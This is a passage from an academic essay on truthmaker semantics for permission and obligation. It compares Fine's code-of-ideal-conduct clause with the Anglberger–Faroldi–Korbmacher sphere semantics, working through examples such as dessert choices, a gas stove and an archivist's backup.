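The same acts comply with both instructions. There are two exact ways to contravene instruction 1: leaving the coat behind, and avoiding both the bus and the train. To contravene instruction 2, you have to contravene both of its options. Either of those acts does this, but you can also contravene the bus option by leaving the coat behind and the train option by avoiding the train. Leaving the coat behind and avoiding the train is therefore an exact way to contravene instruction 2 but not instruction 1, where avoiding the train adds nothing once you leave the coat behind.

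Korbmacher uses sentences of the same form to show that, in the inclusive semantics, replacing a sentence with one that has the same exact content can fail under negation. He also proves that such replacements are safe inside an even number of negations, including none. Sentences that also have the same contravening acts can be swapped everywhere, because the clauses determine a compound sentence's exact content and contravening acts from those of its parts.

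In the replete semantics, if two sentences have the same content, so do their negations. Sergei Odintsov and Heinrich Wansing have argued that a logic should be called hyperintensional only if its operators can distinguish between sentences that the logic itself treats as equivalent. Korbmacher points out that exact entailment meets this standard in the inclusive version, where negation can draw such distinctions, but not in the replete one. For permissions, these distinctions are mainly a practical hazard, because two instructions that seem identical can turn into different prohibitions.

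### Proving and checking exact entailments

Fine and Jago proved that exact entailment in the inclusive semantics is compact and decidable. Compactness means that if a conclusion follows from infinitely many premises, it follows from finitely many of them. Decidability means that a mechanical procedure can always determine whether a conclusion follows from a finite set of premises. They also gave the first sequent-style proof system for exact entailment, which builds proofs from rules for each connective. Korbmacher notes that one of its rules deletes sentences during a proof. A proof can therefore pass through sentences that do not appear in the result, so a program cannot search for a proof just by breaking down the desired result.

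Korbmacher gives three equivalent systems, each of which proves every exact entailment and nothing else. One sets out general laws, one consists of rules for passing from sentence to sentence, and one is a sequent system that allows straightforward proof search. All three cover the inclusive semantics, and small additions extend them to the replete semantics. They don't cover the non-inclusive semantics that Fine uses for imperatives. Korbmacher thinks his results would probably carry over to it, but he leaves the proofs for later work.

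No sentence is a theorem of exact entailment, because no sentence has every state as an exact truthmaker. Even "go home or do not go home" is exactly carried out only by going home or by not going home. Killing the cat is not one of these acts, so permission to go home or not go home no longer implies permission to kill the cat.

In the inclusive semantics, we can easily check by hand whether a single premise entails a conclusion. We treat each sentence letter and each negated letter as an atomic act, and sets of these as compound acts. We then use the clauses to list the acts that comply with the premise and those that comply with the conclusion. If the first list is included in the second, the entailment holds in every act space, and if not, it fails. For example, "A and B" has the single complying act {A, B}, while A has only {A}, so "A and B" does not exactly entail A. The lists can become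 long. An instruction that joins ten choices of the form "A or B" with "and", all using different letters, has 59,049 complying acts, because each choice can be met in three ways.

Knudstorp's *Logics of Truthmaker Semantics* (2023) extends compactness and decidability to a family of truthmaker logics, including the non-inclusive one. To decide whether a conclusion follows, his method runs two searches in parallel. One lists all valid entailments, which is possible because the clauses translate into first-order logic. The other checks finite act spaces for a counterexample. Knudstorp proves that if there is a counterexample, there is a finite one, so one of the searches eventually succeeds. He also proves that exact entailment stays the same whether or not the act space has a null act, and whether or not infinitely many acts can have a fusion.

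Decidability depends on what "not" means. In truthmaker semantics, an act complies with "not A" only if it contravenes A. Under classical negation, every act that does not exactly comply with A would comply with "not A", including an unrelated act such as whistling. Adding classical negation produces a modal logic, and in 2023 nobody knew whether that logic was decidable over act spaces of this kind.

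Knudstorp (2025), in *Diamonds and Dominoes*, proved that no algorithm can decide which formulas of the logic are valid. The proof uses the problem of whether copies of a given finite set of square tiles with coloured edges can cover an infinite quarter of the plane so that touching edges match. Robert Berger had shown that no algorithm can answer this for every set. For each set of tiles, Knudstorp constructs a formula that is valid exactly when the tiles cannot cover the quarter-plane, so an algorithm that decided validity would also solve the tiling problem.

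Aloni and colleagues attribute the difference to classical negation, which the translation of truthmaker logic into this modal logic never uses. A program can therefore always decide whether one instruction exactly entails another when both are built with "and", "or" and the "not" of contravention. If the language can also express "any act that does not exactly comply with A", no program can decide this in every case.

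## Deriving permissions from a code of ideal conduct

The content of the instruction "ask the way" is a set of acts, but whether anyone may perform them depends on some code or authority. In the second part of *Compliance and Command*, Fine represents the code as a set of acts too, so we can compare the acts that carry out an instruction with the acts the code accepts.

### Ideal courses of action

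A code of conduct, in Fine's sense, is a set of ideal courses of action. A course of action is itself an act, usually a fusion of several smaller ones. To be ideal, it has to meet two requirements:

- **Permissibility.** The whole course is acceptable, so someone who follows it does nothing wrong.
- **Adequacy.** The course is enough to discharge every obligation, so someone who follows it has no duties left over.

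Take the host who offers Albert tiramisu or zabaglione. Suppose that he must thank her and leave her silver spoons alone, and that he may have one dessert but not both. Let t be having tiramisu, z having zabaglione, h thanking the host, n leaving the spoons alone and p pocketing one. There are three ideal courses:

- h + n
- t + h + n
- z + h + n

If Albert has tiramisu and walks out, his conduct is not ideal, because he still owes his host thanks. If he has both desserts, thanks her and leaves the spoons, he fulfils every duty, but his conduct is not permissible.

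Each of these courses specifies much less than an ideal world, which would also settle whether Albert whistles on the way home. The code permits only acts that it mentions, so to permit singing at the table, the host must add courses that include singing. The result is a form of strict permission, and weak permission needs a separate clause.

The semantics takes as given which whole courses are permissible, just as standard deontic logic takes the ideal worlds as given, and then determines which statements of the form "you may do X" are true. Although this may look circular, which of these statements are true is a substantive question, because X may be only a small part of a course or something Albert can do in several ways.

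More seriously, one conflict of duties can remove every permission. Suppose Albert has promised his host to stay until midnight and his sister to be home by eleven. He cannot keep both promises, so if an ideal course must be one he can perform, there is no ideal course. No act is then part of an ideal course, so Albert is not permitted even to have the tiramisu. Standard deontic logic rules out such cases by assuming that there is always an ideal world, and a code needs a similar assumption. The alternative is to separate permissions from requirements, as *An Exact Truthmaker Semantics for Permission and Obligation* does by giving each its own sphere.

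The acts in a code can be particular acts or kinds of act. In *Compliance and Command III* (2024), Fine allows either for imperatives and notes that the distinction also applies to deontic statements. The host's offer concerns one guest on one evening, while a house rule about dessert covers many dinners. Fine also limits his account of conditional imperatives to a single agent, which may be a group. If only one portion of tiramisu is left, separate codes for the guests could permit each of them to take it. The host would need a code for the guests as a group to stop more than one of them from relying on that permission.

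### Every way of complying

Fine's clause for permission is:

**PX is true if and only if every act that exactly complies with X is part of an ideal course of action.**

The word "every" departs from standard deontic logic, where one ideal world is enough for a permission. In terms of acts, the standard condition is roughly that at least one way of doing X is part of at least one ideal course. Fine instead requires every way of doing X to be part of at least one ideal course.

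The reason is that a permission leaves the choice of means to the person who has it. If Albert may have a dessert, he should be able to choose either one without asking again. The existential clause would guarantee only that one of them is acceptable. Each dessert must instead be part of *some* ideal course, though no single course need include both.

Like Fine's clause, the open reading of permission has a universal quantifier, but it needed an exception for smoking while robbing the other smokers. Fine's clause doesn't need that exception, because smoking while robbing them does not exactly comply with "smoke". Requiring every way of doing X to be permitted is reasonable when those ways include nothing beyond X.

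The clause makes permission depend on whether an act is *part of* an ideal course, because few of the acts that people ask about are complete courses. Having tiramisu does not discharge Albert's duty to thank the host, but it is permitted because it is part of t + h + n, which does discharge that duty.

The same clause deals with Eve's garden, where one of infinitely many apples is bad. Suppose the only ideal course is to eat all the safe apples and leave the bad one. Any exact way of eating almost all the safe apples is part of that course, so Eve may eat almost all the safe apples. But some exact ways of eating almost all the apples include eating the bad one. These are not part of the course, so she has no permission to eat almost all the apples.

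### Testing the inferences at dinner

Albert's code is small enough to check by hand. T is "have tiramisu", Z is "have zabaglione", H is "thank the host" and S is "pocket a spoon". For simplicity, there is just one way to carry out each, and the only way to contravene S is to leave the spoons alone.

| Instruction | Acts that exactly comply | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| T | t | Yes |
| T or Z | t, z | Yes |
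| T and Z | t + z | No |
| (T or Z) and (T or Z) | t, z, t + z | No |
| T and S | t + p | No |
| T or S | t, p | No |
| S or not S | p, n | No |
| T and H | t + h | Yes |

Free choice holds for any code because every act that exactly complies with A or with B also complies with "A or B". No other acts comply with "A or B", so the converse holds too, and P(A or B) is equivalent to PA together with PB. The converse depends on the non-inclusive clause for "or". With the inclusive clause, the host's offer would be false under this code, because the offer would also cover having both desserts.

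The table has counterexamples to several general rules. Albert may have tiramisu, but he may not have tiramisu and pocket a spoon, so permission for one act does not imply permission for that act together with another. The disjunction "have tiramisu or pocket a spoon" is not permitted either, so Ross's inference for permission, from an act to a disjunction containing it, also fails. Albert may have either dessert but not both, so permission for each of two acts does not imply permission to do both.

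The fourth row shows that PX does not imply P(X and X) when there are several ways of doing X. This could matter when someone compiles a code from several documents. If an invitation and a menu both offer a dessert, and a secretary merges the two offers with "and", the merged permission is false. This errs on the side of caution, since it removes a permission rather than creating one. The secretary could avoid the error by deleting the duplicate.

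Tautologies are not automatically permitted either. P(S or not S) is true only if Albert may pocket a spoon and may also leave the spoons alone. The one exception is trivial. Elgin's *Compliance and Conjunction* mentions that Fine's language has a symbol for an instruction with which the null act complies. The null act is part of every course, so this instruction is permitted whenever the code has an ideal course.

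The wallet derivation now stops at its third line. Suppose there are two ideal courses of action, asking the way aloud and asking by map, and in both you leave the wallet alone. Then you may ask the way, but you may not "ask and steal, or ask and not steal", because two of the acts that comply with it are thefts. This result doesn't require a separate rule against stealing, since no ideal course includes stealing.

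### Turning on the gas and lighting the stove

The cases discussed earlier, such as the farm stall, suggested that permission for a whole should not always extend to its parts. Under Fine's clause it always does, so P(X and Y) implies PX. Suppose that you may do X and Y, and let x be any act that complies with X and y any act that complies with Y. Their fusion complies with "X and Y", so it is part of some ideal course. Since x is part of the fusion, x is part of that course too. This holds for every act that complies with X, so you may do X.

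The proof requires only that there is at least one way of doing Y. If there were none, no act would comply with "X and Y", and the universal clause would make "X and Y" permitted by default. Elgin argues that some acts comply with "X and Y" without being fusions of this kind, and he thinks these cases also cause problems for the deontic semantics. His objection does not affect this proof, which relies only on the claim that the fusions do comply, and he accepts that claim.

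If a cook may turn on the gas and light the stove, it follows that she may turn on the gas. On its own, that conclusion sounds like permission to fill the kitchen with gas.

Fine accepts the inference, and his clause offers a way to defend it. An act only has to be part of an ideal course to be permitted. Permission to turn on the gas is therefore permission to do so along with everything else that is required, and it does not entitle the cook to stop there. The dangerous permission would be "turn on the gas and leave the stove unlit", which is false because no ideal course includes both. It would also be odd to tell a cook holding a lit match that she may light the stove but may not turn on the gas.

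The sentence may still sound wrong in English, but Fine does not treat that as decisive. Throughout the series, he says his aim is regimentation rather than description. He wants a clear way to represent reasoning about imperatives, which need not follow ordinary usage in every case.

The defence is coherent, but it makes a permission less useful as a guide to action. Albert had to thank the host whether or not he ate the tiramisu, but the cook has to light the stove only because she turned on the gas. If she reads only "you may turn on the gas", she has no warning that doing so creates a new requirement. Similarly, a customer at the farm stall who relied on the derived permission alone would leave without paying. Before acting on a permission, then, one has to find an ideal course that includes the act and be ready to complete it.

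It would be more natural to write "you may take the eggs if you pay for them". Fine leaves conditional permission to the fourth and last part of his series, but his treatment of conditional imperatives shows that the word "if" needs the same care as "may". He takes the imperative "if it rains, take an umbrella", which one might endorse without endorsing "if it rains and there is a strong wind, take an umbrella". The trouble arises as follows:

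1. If it rains, take an umbrella. (Assumption.)
2. "It rains" is equivalent to "it rains, or it rains and there is a strong wind". (Propositional logic.)
3. If it rains, or it rains and there is a strong wind, take an umbrella. (From 1 and 2, by replacement of equivalents.)
4. If it rains and there is a strong wind, take an umbrella. (From 3, because an instruction for "A or B" covers each case.)

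This derivation is close to the wallet one, with an extra circumstance in place of the theft. Fine blocks it in the same way, by rejecting line 3. A conditional permission would need similar protection. Otherwise, permission to turn on the gas if somebody is cooking would also apply when somebody is cooking and the pipe leaks.

### Courses between two ideal ones

Fine also applies the convexity condition of the replete semantics to codes of conduct. Under this condition, y is ideal if it contains an ideal x and is part of an ideal z. The two requirements on a code make this plausible. Since x discharges every obligation, so does the larger course y, and since z is acceptable as a whole, its part y should be acceptable too.

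Adding these intermediate courses to a code never creates a new permission, because any act that is part of y is also part of z and so was already permitted. It changes only the list of courses that someone may follow and then stop.

That can still matter. Suppose a machine is safe if the operator presses both of its two buttons or neither, but pressing just one starts a fire. If pressing neither is the null act, then the null act is ideal and so is pressing both. Pressing the first button contains the null act and is part of pressing both, so by convexity it is ideal too, and the operator can start a fire without violating the code.

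The reply is that pressing neither button is the fusion of leaving the first alone and leaving the second alone, not the null act. That fusion is not part of pressing both, so no course lies between pressing neither and pressing both, and convexity adds nothing. "Press the first button" is still permitted as part of pressing both, just as turning on the gas is permitted as part of lighting the stove, but "press the first button and leave the second alone" is not permitted.

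This reply treats omissions as acts, an assumption Elgin makes explicit when he explains how one complies with "do not bring dessert". It also requires the writer of a code to specify acts more carefully. In the kitchen example, one ideal course should be "leave the gas off" and another "turn on the gas and light the stove". If the writer uses the null act instead of "leave the gas off", convexity makes it ideal to turn on the gas and stop there. The second course must also include lighting the stove promptly, because a fusion does not fix the order or timing of its parts.

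### When one option is a contradiction

A universal clause is sensitive to every item in the content of an instruction, even one that nobody could carry out. Consider "do not have the tiramisu, and have the tiramisu or the zabaglione". This is a clumsy instruction, but a guest could follow it by declining the tiramisu and having the zabaglione. Yet if contradictions are never permitted, neither is this. With X for having the tiramisu and Y for having the zabaglione, the proof is:

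1. P(not X, and X or Y). (Assumption.)
2. P((not X and X) or (not X and Y)). (From 1, because the two instructions have the same content.)
3. P(not X and X). (From 2, by the free choice principle.)

Line 3 is false, so line 1 is too. The instruction's content includes the impossible fusion of declining the tiramisu and having it, and no ideal course contains that fusion.

If we ignored impossible acts and asked only whether every *possible* way of complying is part of an ideal course, "have the tiramisu and do not have it" would be permitted by default, because there is no possible way of complying with it. Requiring at least one possible way solves this problem, but free choice then fails for some instructions. For example, Albert would be permitted to have zabaglione, or both have and not have tiramisu, without being permitted to do the second.

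A second argument suggests that the original result is less strange than it looks. Let X be "pocket a spoon" and Y "have the zabaglione". If Albert may "not pocket a spoon, and pocket a spoon or have the zabaglione", then by the inference from whole to part he may pocket a spoon or have the zabaglione, and so, by free choice, he may pocket a spoon. This derivation does not use the contradiction. Anyone who keeps both free choice and the inference from whole to part must therefore reject that permission whenever X is forbidden, and the host should write "do not pocket a spoon, and have the zabaglione" instead. The two instructions are equivalent in classical logic, so she can still permit what she had in mind.

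The cases are awkward when the code permits X on its own. Suppose Albert may have either of two desserts. A host who tells him he may skip the tiramisu and have one of the two desserts seems to have given him a permission. To make that permission true, we have to remove the impossible option, in which he both skips the tiramisu and has it, before applying the clause.

### The laws of permission in DL

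Fine's formal system DL deals with obligation as well as permission. For permission, three laws do most of the work, and each of them holds under the clause:

- P(X or Y) is equivalent to PX and PY.
- P(X and Y) implies PX, and likewise PY.
- If the rules for "not", "and" and "or" give X and Y the same exact content, then PX is equivalent to PY.

The third law replaces the general rule about logical equivalents. It allows harmless rewordings, such as turning "H and (T or Z)" into "(H and T) or (H and Z)", but not the step in the wallet derivation.

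In DL, there is only one way to comply with each atom, the simplest kind of instruction. If one can ask the way aloud or by pointing at a map, "ask the way" is not an atom and has to be written as "ask aloud or point at the map", with an atom for each. When A is an atom, PA and P(A and A) imply each other, but this fails for compound instructions such as "T or Z". Replacing an atom in a valid law of DL with another formula therefore does not always give another valid law, as it does in most logics.

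The restriction makes permissions easier to check. Suppose Albert wants to know whether he may thank the host and have tiramisu or zabaglione. By the third law, this is the same as asking whether he may either thank her and have tiramisu or thank her and have zabaglione. The first law splits this into two permissions, one for each dessert. Each permission involves exactly one act, t + h for tiramisu and z + h for zabaglione. Albert checks whether each act is part of an ideal course, and both are.

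The same procedure works for any instruction built from atoms. One moves the negations inwards until they apply only to atoms, distributes "and" over "or", and splits the result into separate permissions. If there is also only one way of contravening each atom, each permission concerns a single act. The number of permissions can grow quickly. An instruction that joins ten two-atom choices with "and", using twenty different atoms, splits into 1,024 permissions.

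Fine's third paper explains why he cares about such a standard form. He imagines someone giving information and instructions to a robot, which must work out what to do. The instructions may come in any form, including negations of other instructions, and the robot needs to convert them into one that makes clear how to follow them. He thinks this matters more for instructions than for information, because with information we care mostly about what follows from it. For a permission, the standard form is a list of acts to compare with the code.

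DL has no sentences of the form PPX. The operator P applies to an instruction, which people can carry out or violate, and the result is a statement, which is true or false. The clause for P depends on which acts comply with an instruction such as "Have tiramisu". No acts comply with the statement "Albert may have tiramisu", so the clause cannot be applied to it.

It can still be permissible to give permission. For example, a manager may be permitted to let her staff leave early. Letting them leave early is something she does, so DL can treat "let the staff leave early" as an atomic instruction like any other. If she then lets them leave early, the code for her staff may change. The atomic instruction alone does not capture this change, because a code of conduct only fixes what is permitted at a given time.

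## Listing the permitted acts directly

Many permissions begin with an act. A passenger may board a train because he has bought a ticket, and staff may go home early because their manager said so. A code of ideal conduct records the results of such acts but not the acts themselves. In *An Exact Truthmaker Semantics for Permission and Obligation*, Anglberger, Faroldi and Korbmacher start from the granting act. They assign every act a list of the acts it makes permissible, which need not belong to an ideal course of action.

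### From single acts to sentences

The basic units are atomic acts, such as Barack Obama's opening his pen on a particular morning. A complex act is a set of atomic acts performed together, so the fusion of two acts contains the atomic acts of both. A generic action is a set of complex acts, one for each way of performing it. For example, Obama might refill his pen by opening it and inserting either a blue cartridge or a black one. These are two complex acts, and the generic action of refilling the pen contains both.

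Sentences stand for generic actions. Each simple sentence has one list of acts that exactly carry it out and another of acts that exactly prevent it. Obama can't refill the pen while he is signing a document with it, so his ways of signing are among the acts that prevent "Obama refills the pen". "Not", "and" and "or" follow van Fraassen's non-inclusive clauses.

The semantics also specifies which atomic acts people have performed. A sentence is true if they have performed every part of at least one act that carries it out. Anglberger and colleagues consider only models in which the performed acts either carry out or prevent each simple sentence, but not both. Truth therefore follows classical logic, though classically equivalent sentences can differ in content.

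### What a day ticket permits

The sphere of permissions of an atomic act is the set of complex acts that it makes permissible. Suppose that Johannes buys a day ticket for Munich's public transport at 8 a.m. on 7 March 2016. The sphere of that purchase includes these acts, among others:

- taking the U3 to Moosach at 8:04
- taking the U6 to Marienplatz at 8:08
- taking the S3 from Marienplatz to Haidhausen at 7 p.m.

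Other acts, such as whistling on the platform, may have an empty sphere. The sphere of a complex act contains everything in the spheres of its atomic parts. Acts also have a sphere of requirements, which matters for obligation. Checking in at an airport, for example, permits a traveller to go to the gate and requires him to keep his luggage with him.

The clause for permission is:

**An act exactly makes PA true if and only if its sphere of permissions contains every act that exactly carries out A.**

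PA is then true if every way of doing A is in the sphere of something somebody has done. Johannes may take the U3 or the U6 because his purchase permits both rides. The permissions can also come from different acts. If he had bought one ticket for the U-Bahn and another for the S-Bahn, the two purchases would permit him to travel by either.

Free choice and its converse both hold, for the same reason as under Fine's clause. Here P(A or B) and "PA and PB" even have the same exact truthmakers, so whatever makes a choice between two options permissible also makes each option permissible, and vice versa.

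The spheres contain only what someone has put in them. The list for the day ticket names single trips, so it doesn't permit Johannes to take both the U3 in the morning and the S3 in the evening. A full list would need an entry for every combination of trips he could make, or 1,023 entries for ten compatible trips. A code of ideal conduct permits every part of an ideal course, so it could permit the same combinations with one course that includes all ten trips.

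Pooling the spheres also has limits. Suppose a bank lets a clerk open the safe only when two officers have signed a form. Neither signature alone permits this, so under pooling the two together do not permit it either. Representing the rule requires treating the joint signing as a single atomic act. Further acts also cannot take a permission away, since performing more acts only adds to the pool.

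On this account, nothing is permitted if nobody has done anything. That is awkward for standing permissions, such as permission to walk in a public park, which do not seem to depend on any particular act. Anglberger and colleagues suggest assuming that somebody has always done something and letting every possible act grant the standing permissions. Alternatively, they suggest adding an empty act, which always counts as performed, and putting the standing permissions in its sphere.

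### Two acts are enough to block the unwanted conjunction

To show that PA does not imply P(A and B), the paper uses a model with two atomic acts, a and b. Only a carries out A, and only b carries out B. Somebody has performed a but not b, and the sphere of a contains only a.

PA is true because the one way of doing A is in the sphere of a performed act. The only way of doing A and B is a + b, which is not in any sphere, so P(A and B) is false. Here a permits itself only to keep the model small, and a third act could grant the permission instead. The wallet derivation fails in this model too, again without any rule against B.

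### Backing up a file and deleting it

The list and the code treat the parts of a permitted act differently. Suppose an archivist has permission to back up a file and delete it. Let b be the only way to back up the file and d the only way to delete it, and assume the backup comes first.

In the 2016 semantics, the archivist's supervisor gives the permission by an act whose sphere contains only b + d. In Fine's semantics, suppose the two ideal courses are b and b + d. The archivist must then back up the file and may also delete it.

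| The archivist may ... | The list contains only b + d | The ideal courses are b and b + d |
|---|---|---|
| back up the file and delete it | True | True |
| delete the file | False | True |
| back up the file | False | True |
| delete the file and not back it up | False | False |

Permission to back up and delete the file also permits deletion alone under the code, because d is part of b + d, but not under the list. The code still protects the file through a separate obligation to make a backup, since every ideal course includes one. An archivist who deletes the file without backing it up violates that obligation. As with the cook and the gas, someone who reads only the permission won't learn of it.

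Backing up the file is harmless, but it isn't permitted on its own either, so an archivist who makes the copy and is then called away has done something that no permission covers. The supervisor can fix this by adding b to the list. The list and the code then contain the same two acts and differ only on d.

The list approach also has an odd result. An archivist who performs b + d thereby deletes the file, although "you may delete the file" is false. Its falsity can only mean that deletion is not permitted by itself, not that every deletion is wrong. Reading a single statement can therefore mislead the archivist under either approach. With the list, she may not realize that she can delete the file as part of the pair, which is a less serious error than losing the file, as she may with the code.

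Suppose the archivist may also do nothing. Adding the null act to the list permits that and changes nothing else. Adding it to the code makes the ideal courses the null act, b, and b + d. As expected, there is then no outright duty to make a backup, but the code should still rule out deletion without one. However, d contains the null act and is part of b + d, so the convexity condition makes d an ideal course too, and the archivist may delete the only copy without making a backup.

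As in the kitchen example, the remedy is to replace the null act in the code with "keep the file". "You may delete the file" is still true after this change, because d is part of b + d.

The approaches agree whenever the list contains every part of each act on it. If we list all the parts of the ideal courses and apply the 2016 clause, we get exactly the permissions that Fine's clause gives. The list is therefore more flexible, since whoever writes it can choose which parts to include. But they must decide on each part, and leaving one out removes a permission that people might reasonably have expected.

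### Permission to give permission

Fine's system has no sentences of the form PPA. In the 2016 semantics, acts make permissions true, so PPA means that every act that would permit A is itself permissible. Anglberger and colleagues give permissions exact truthmakers partly to make sense of such sentences, and partly because truth conditions alone would not give the content of a permission.

But the clause does not work well for nested permissions. Let A be "the staff leave early" and B be "the manager empties the till".

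1. PPA. (Assumption: it is permitted that the staff be permitted to leave early.)
2. Every exact truthmaker of PA is in the sphere of a performed act. (From 1, by the clause for P.)
3. If an act x is an exact truthmaker of PA, so is x + y, for any act y. (The sphere of x + y contains everything in the sphere of x.)
4. Every exact truthmaker of "PA and B" is also an exact truthmaker of PA. (From 3, because it is the fusion of a truthmaker of PA and a truthmaker of B.)
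5. Every exact truthmaker of "PA and B" is in the sphere of a performed act. (From 2 and 4.)
6. P(PA and B). (From 5, by the clause for P.)

Permission to let the staff leave early is thus also permission to let them leave early and empty the till. The semantics blocks this unwanted inference when A is an ordinary act, but not in this case.

Line 3 conflicts with the idea that an exact truthmaker should have no irrelevant parts. Suppose the manager steals from the till while telling the staff they may go. The theft contributes nothing to their permission, but under the clause the whole performance, including the theft, exactly makes the permission true. Exactness was supposed to prevent this problem, which the open reading had with smoking while robbing the other smokers.

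In practice, PPA will usually be false. Suppose the shop's owner has authorised the manager to let the staff go, and the sphere of this authorisation contains only the manager's announcement. PPA should be true. But making the announcement while emptying the till is also a truthmaker of PA, and the owner hasn't permitted that. The fusion of all the acts in the model is another truthmaker of PA, so PPA is true only if the manager may do all of them together, or if no act can permit A, in which case the condition holds by default.

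It would help if the clause also required each atomic part of the granting act to permit at least one way of doing A. Emptying the till doesn't permit anyone to leave early, so the announcement made during the theft would no longer qualify. The owner's authorisation would then make PPA true without making P(PA and B) true.

Statements with a single P keep their truth values under this change, because we can discard the irrelevant parts of what people have done. P(A or B) also still has the same exact truthmakers as "PA and PB". If an act grants a choice between A and B, each of its atomic parts permits some way of doing one or the other, so the act is the fusion of a part that grants A and a part that grants B.

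This last result would fail if we accepted only the smallest acts that grant a permission. Suppose Johannes buys a U-Bahn ticket and then a ticket for the whole network. The two purchases together are the fusion of an act that permits the U-Bahn and one that permits the S-Bahn, but they are not a smallest act that permits both, because the network ticket alone would have been enough.

The 2016 semantics needs a separate fix for denials of permission. If nothing that people have done permits A, the totality of performed acts exactly makes PA false. If something does permit A, PA has no exact falsemaker, so "not PA" has no exact truthmaker. The conditions for P(not PA) and P(not PA and B) then hold vacuously. Once Johannes may take the U3, it follows that he may be refused the U3 and have his wallet stolen. To avoid this, the semantics would need to count acts of refusing or withholding permission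 even when nobody has performed them.

*Exact Truthmaker Semantics for Modal Logics* (Kim 2024) gives exact truthmakers to statements of possibility and necessity. A state makes "possibly A" true if it allows an exact truthmaker of A, and "necessarily A" true if it bans every exact truthmaker of "not A". Kim proves soundness and completeness for a well-known family of modal logics. The clause for possibility can't be used unchanged for P, because allowing one way of doing "A or B" would be enough to permit the disjunction, and free choice would fail.

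### A replacement rule that proves too much

Anglberger and colleagues also give axioms for their logic. They add a sign meaning "has the same exact truthmakers in every model as" and use it to state laws, such as that "A or A" has the same exact truthmakers as A. (The distribution law is evidently misprinted, with an "or" where there should be an "and".) For permission they add one axiom, which says that P(A or B) has the same exact truthmakers as "PA and PB". Obligation has a similar axiom, and the rest is classical propositional logic. A rule called Replacement connects these parts by letting B replace A anywhere in a sentence if A and B have the same exact truthmakers.

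According to the paper, this system proves exactly the sentences that the semantics makes valid. As printed, it proves too much.

1. P(not A). (Assumption.)
2. "A or A" has the same exact truthmakers as A. (Axiom.)
3. P(not (A or A)). (From 1 and 2, by Replacement.)
4. P(not A and not A). (From 3, because "not (A or A)" has the same exact truthmakers as "not A and not A".)

The semantics does not support this conclusion. Let A be "accept the invitation", and suppose that a guest can decline by telephone or by letter. The host permits either but not both, because she tallies refusals and would otherwise count the guest twice. The sphere of her permission therefore contains the telephone call and the letter, but not their fusion.

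P(not A) is true because the host permits each way of not accepting. But "not A and not A" has three exact truthmakers: the call, the letter, and the call together with the letter. The last is not in the sphere, so P(not A and not A) is false.

The derivation goes wrong at line 3. The rule assumes that if two sentences have the same truthmakers, their negations do too. The same acts carry out A and "A or A", but different acts can prevent them. To prevent "A or A", the guest must prevent each half, and he can prevent one half in one way and the other half in a different way at the same time.

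The rule permits one more refusal than was meant, which gives the host little to complain about, but it also lets Albert have two desserts. Let T be "have tiramisu" and Z be "have zabaglione".

1. P(T or Z). (Assumption.)
2. P((T or Z) and (T or Z)). (From 1, by the previous derivation with "not (T or Z)" in place of A, removing double negations.)
3. P((T and T) or (T and Z) or (Z and T) or (Z and Z)). (From 2, by distributing "and" over "or".)
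4. P(T and Z). (From 3, by free choice.)

This time the counterexample needs only one way of having each dessert. If the host's sphere contains the act of having tiramisu and the act of having zabaglione, but not the act of having both, the assumption is true and the conclusion is false. So the printed system proves that anyone who may choose between two things may have both, although the semantics is meant to distinguish those permissions.

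No correction to the paper seems to have been published. In a thesis, *A Hyperintensional Approach To Normativity* (2017), Faroldi proves that his own hyperintensional deontic logic is sound and complete for a version of truthmaker semantics. That result can't make the printed rule sound, because the models above are counterexamples to the rule.

We can repair the rule by restricting where replacements may happen. Korbmacher's restriction for exact entailment allows replacement only inside an even number of negations. It works here if we count only the negations between the replaced sentence and the nearest P, O or sameness sign around it. "Implies" has to be written out first, because it abbreviates a formula with "not" in it. Negations further out don't matter, because the acts that make PA true or false depend only on which acts carry out A. A sentence that isn't inside any of these operators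 can be replaced freely, since only its truth value matters there.

This restriction blocks line 3 of the invitation derivation, because one negation stands between P and the replaced sentence. The paper's three sample derivations are still allowed. One of them passes from P(not not (A or B)) to PA, which is safe because no negation stands between P and the replaced sentence, "not not (A or B)". Fine's law for permission never needed such a restriction, because it compares the exact contents of the two complete instructions after P.

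Without the faulty replacements, however, the remaining axioms can't prove that P(A and A) implies PA. The inference is valid in the semantics, because every way of doing A is also a way of doing "A and A". But the axioms would all still hold if doing the same act twice counted as a different act from doing it once, and the inference would then fail. Adding the law that "(A and A) or A" has the same exact truthmakers as "A and A" would fill this gap. It would take a new completeness proof to settle whether the system would then prove every valid sentence without nested operators.

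One could instead keep the rule and adopt the replete semantics, where Korbmacher proves that unrestricted replacement is safe for exact entailment. But "tiramisu or zabaglione" would then cover having both, so permission for each dessert would no longer imply permission for the disjunction, and the axiom for permission would fail.

Korbmacher also sketches a simpler way to build a logic of permission. It combines classical logic with one of his proof systems for exact entailment and connects them with a single rule: if A exactly entails B, then PB implies PA. The rule is sound, and he leaves completeness for later work. But his systems use the inclusive or the replete semantics, so permission to drink gin or whiskey would again include permission to drink both.

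## Adding prohibitions and obligations

A museum puts up a sign: "Visitors may not take photographs or use their phones." Visitors understand that both are forbidden. Neither Fine's clause for permission nor the 2016 one gives this result. P(A or B) is true when every way of doing A or B is permitted, so denying it means only that at least one way is not permitted.

Double prohibition, the principle that "not P(A or B)" implies both "not PA" and "not PB", gives the wrong result for Albert's dinner. Albert may have tiramisu, but "Albert may have tiramisu or pocket a spoon" is false because no ideal course includes pocketing a spoon. By double prohibition, it follows that he may not have tiramisu.

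Goldstein finds the same failure in alternative semantics, where a disjunction presents each option separately and "may" applies to all of them. Free choice then holds on any notion of possibility, but double prohibition fails whenever one option is possible and another is not.

Goldstein's own repair leaves such mixed cases undefined. Aloni (2022), in *Logic and conversation*, instead uses a bilateral logic, which has separate conditions for accepting and rejecting a sentence. It evaluates sentences at sets of worlds. As Aloni and colleagues explain, a set supports "A or B" if it is the union of two sets, one supporting A and the other B. Free choice follows once empty sets are ruled out, since both options must then be open possibilities. Rejecting "A or B", however, requires rejecting both A and B, and accepting "not A" means rejecting A.

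Truthmaker semantics already treats "not", "and" and "or" by specifying both the acts that comply with a sentence and the acts that contravene it. Only the permission operator P lacks a matching account of denial. The simplest repair is to leave P unchanged and express prohibitions with the obligation operator O.

### Forbidding and failing to permit

To forbid something is to require people to refrain from it. Fine has two clauses for obligation, and the simpler one, for "limited-choice" obligation, is enough here:

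**OX is true if and only if every ideal course of action contains an act that exactly complies with X.**

X is forbidden when O(not X) is true, which means that every ideal course contains an act that exactly contravenes X. Albert is forbidden to pocket a spoon because all three of his ideal courses include leaving the spoons alone.

Double prohibition holds for prohibitions of this kind. Any act that contravenes "A or B" is a fusion of an act that contravenes A and an act that contravenes B, so if every ideal course contains such a fusion, it also contains both parts. The museum should therefore write its rule as O(not (A or B)).

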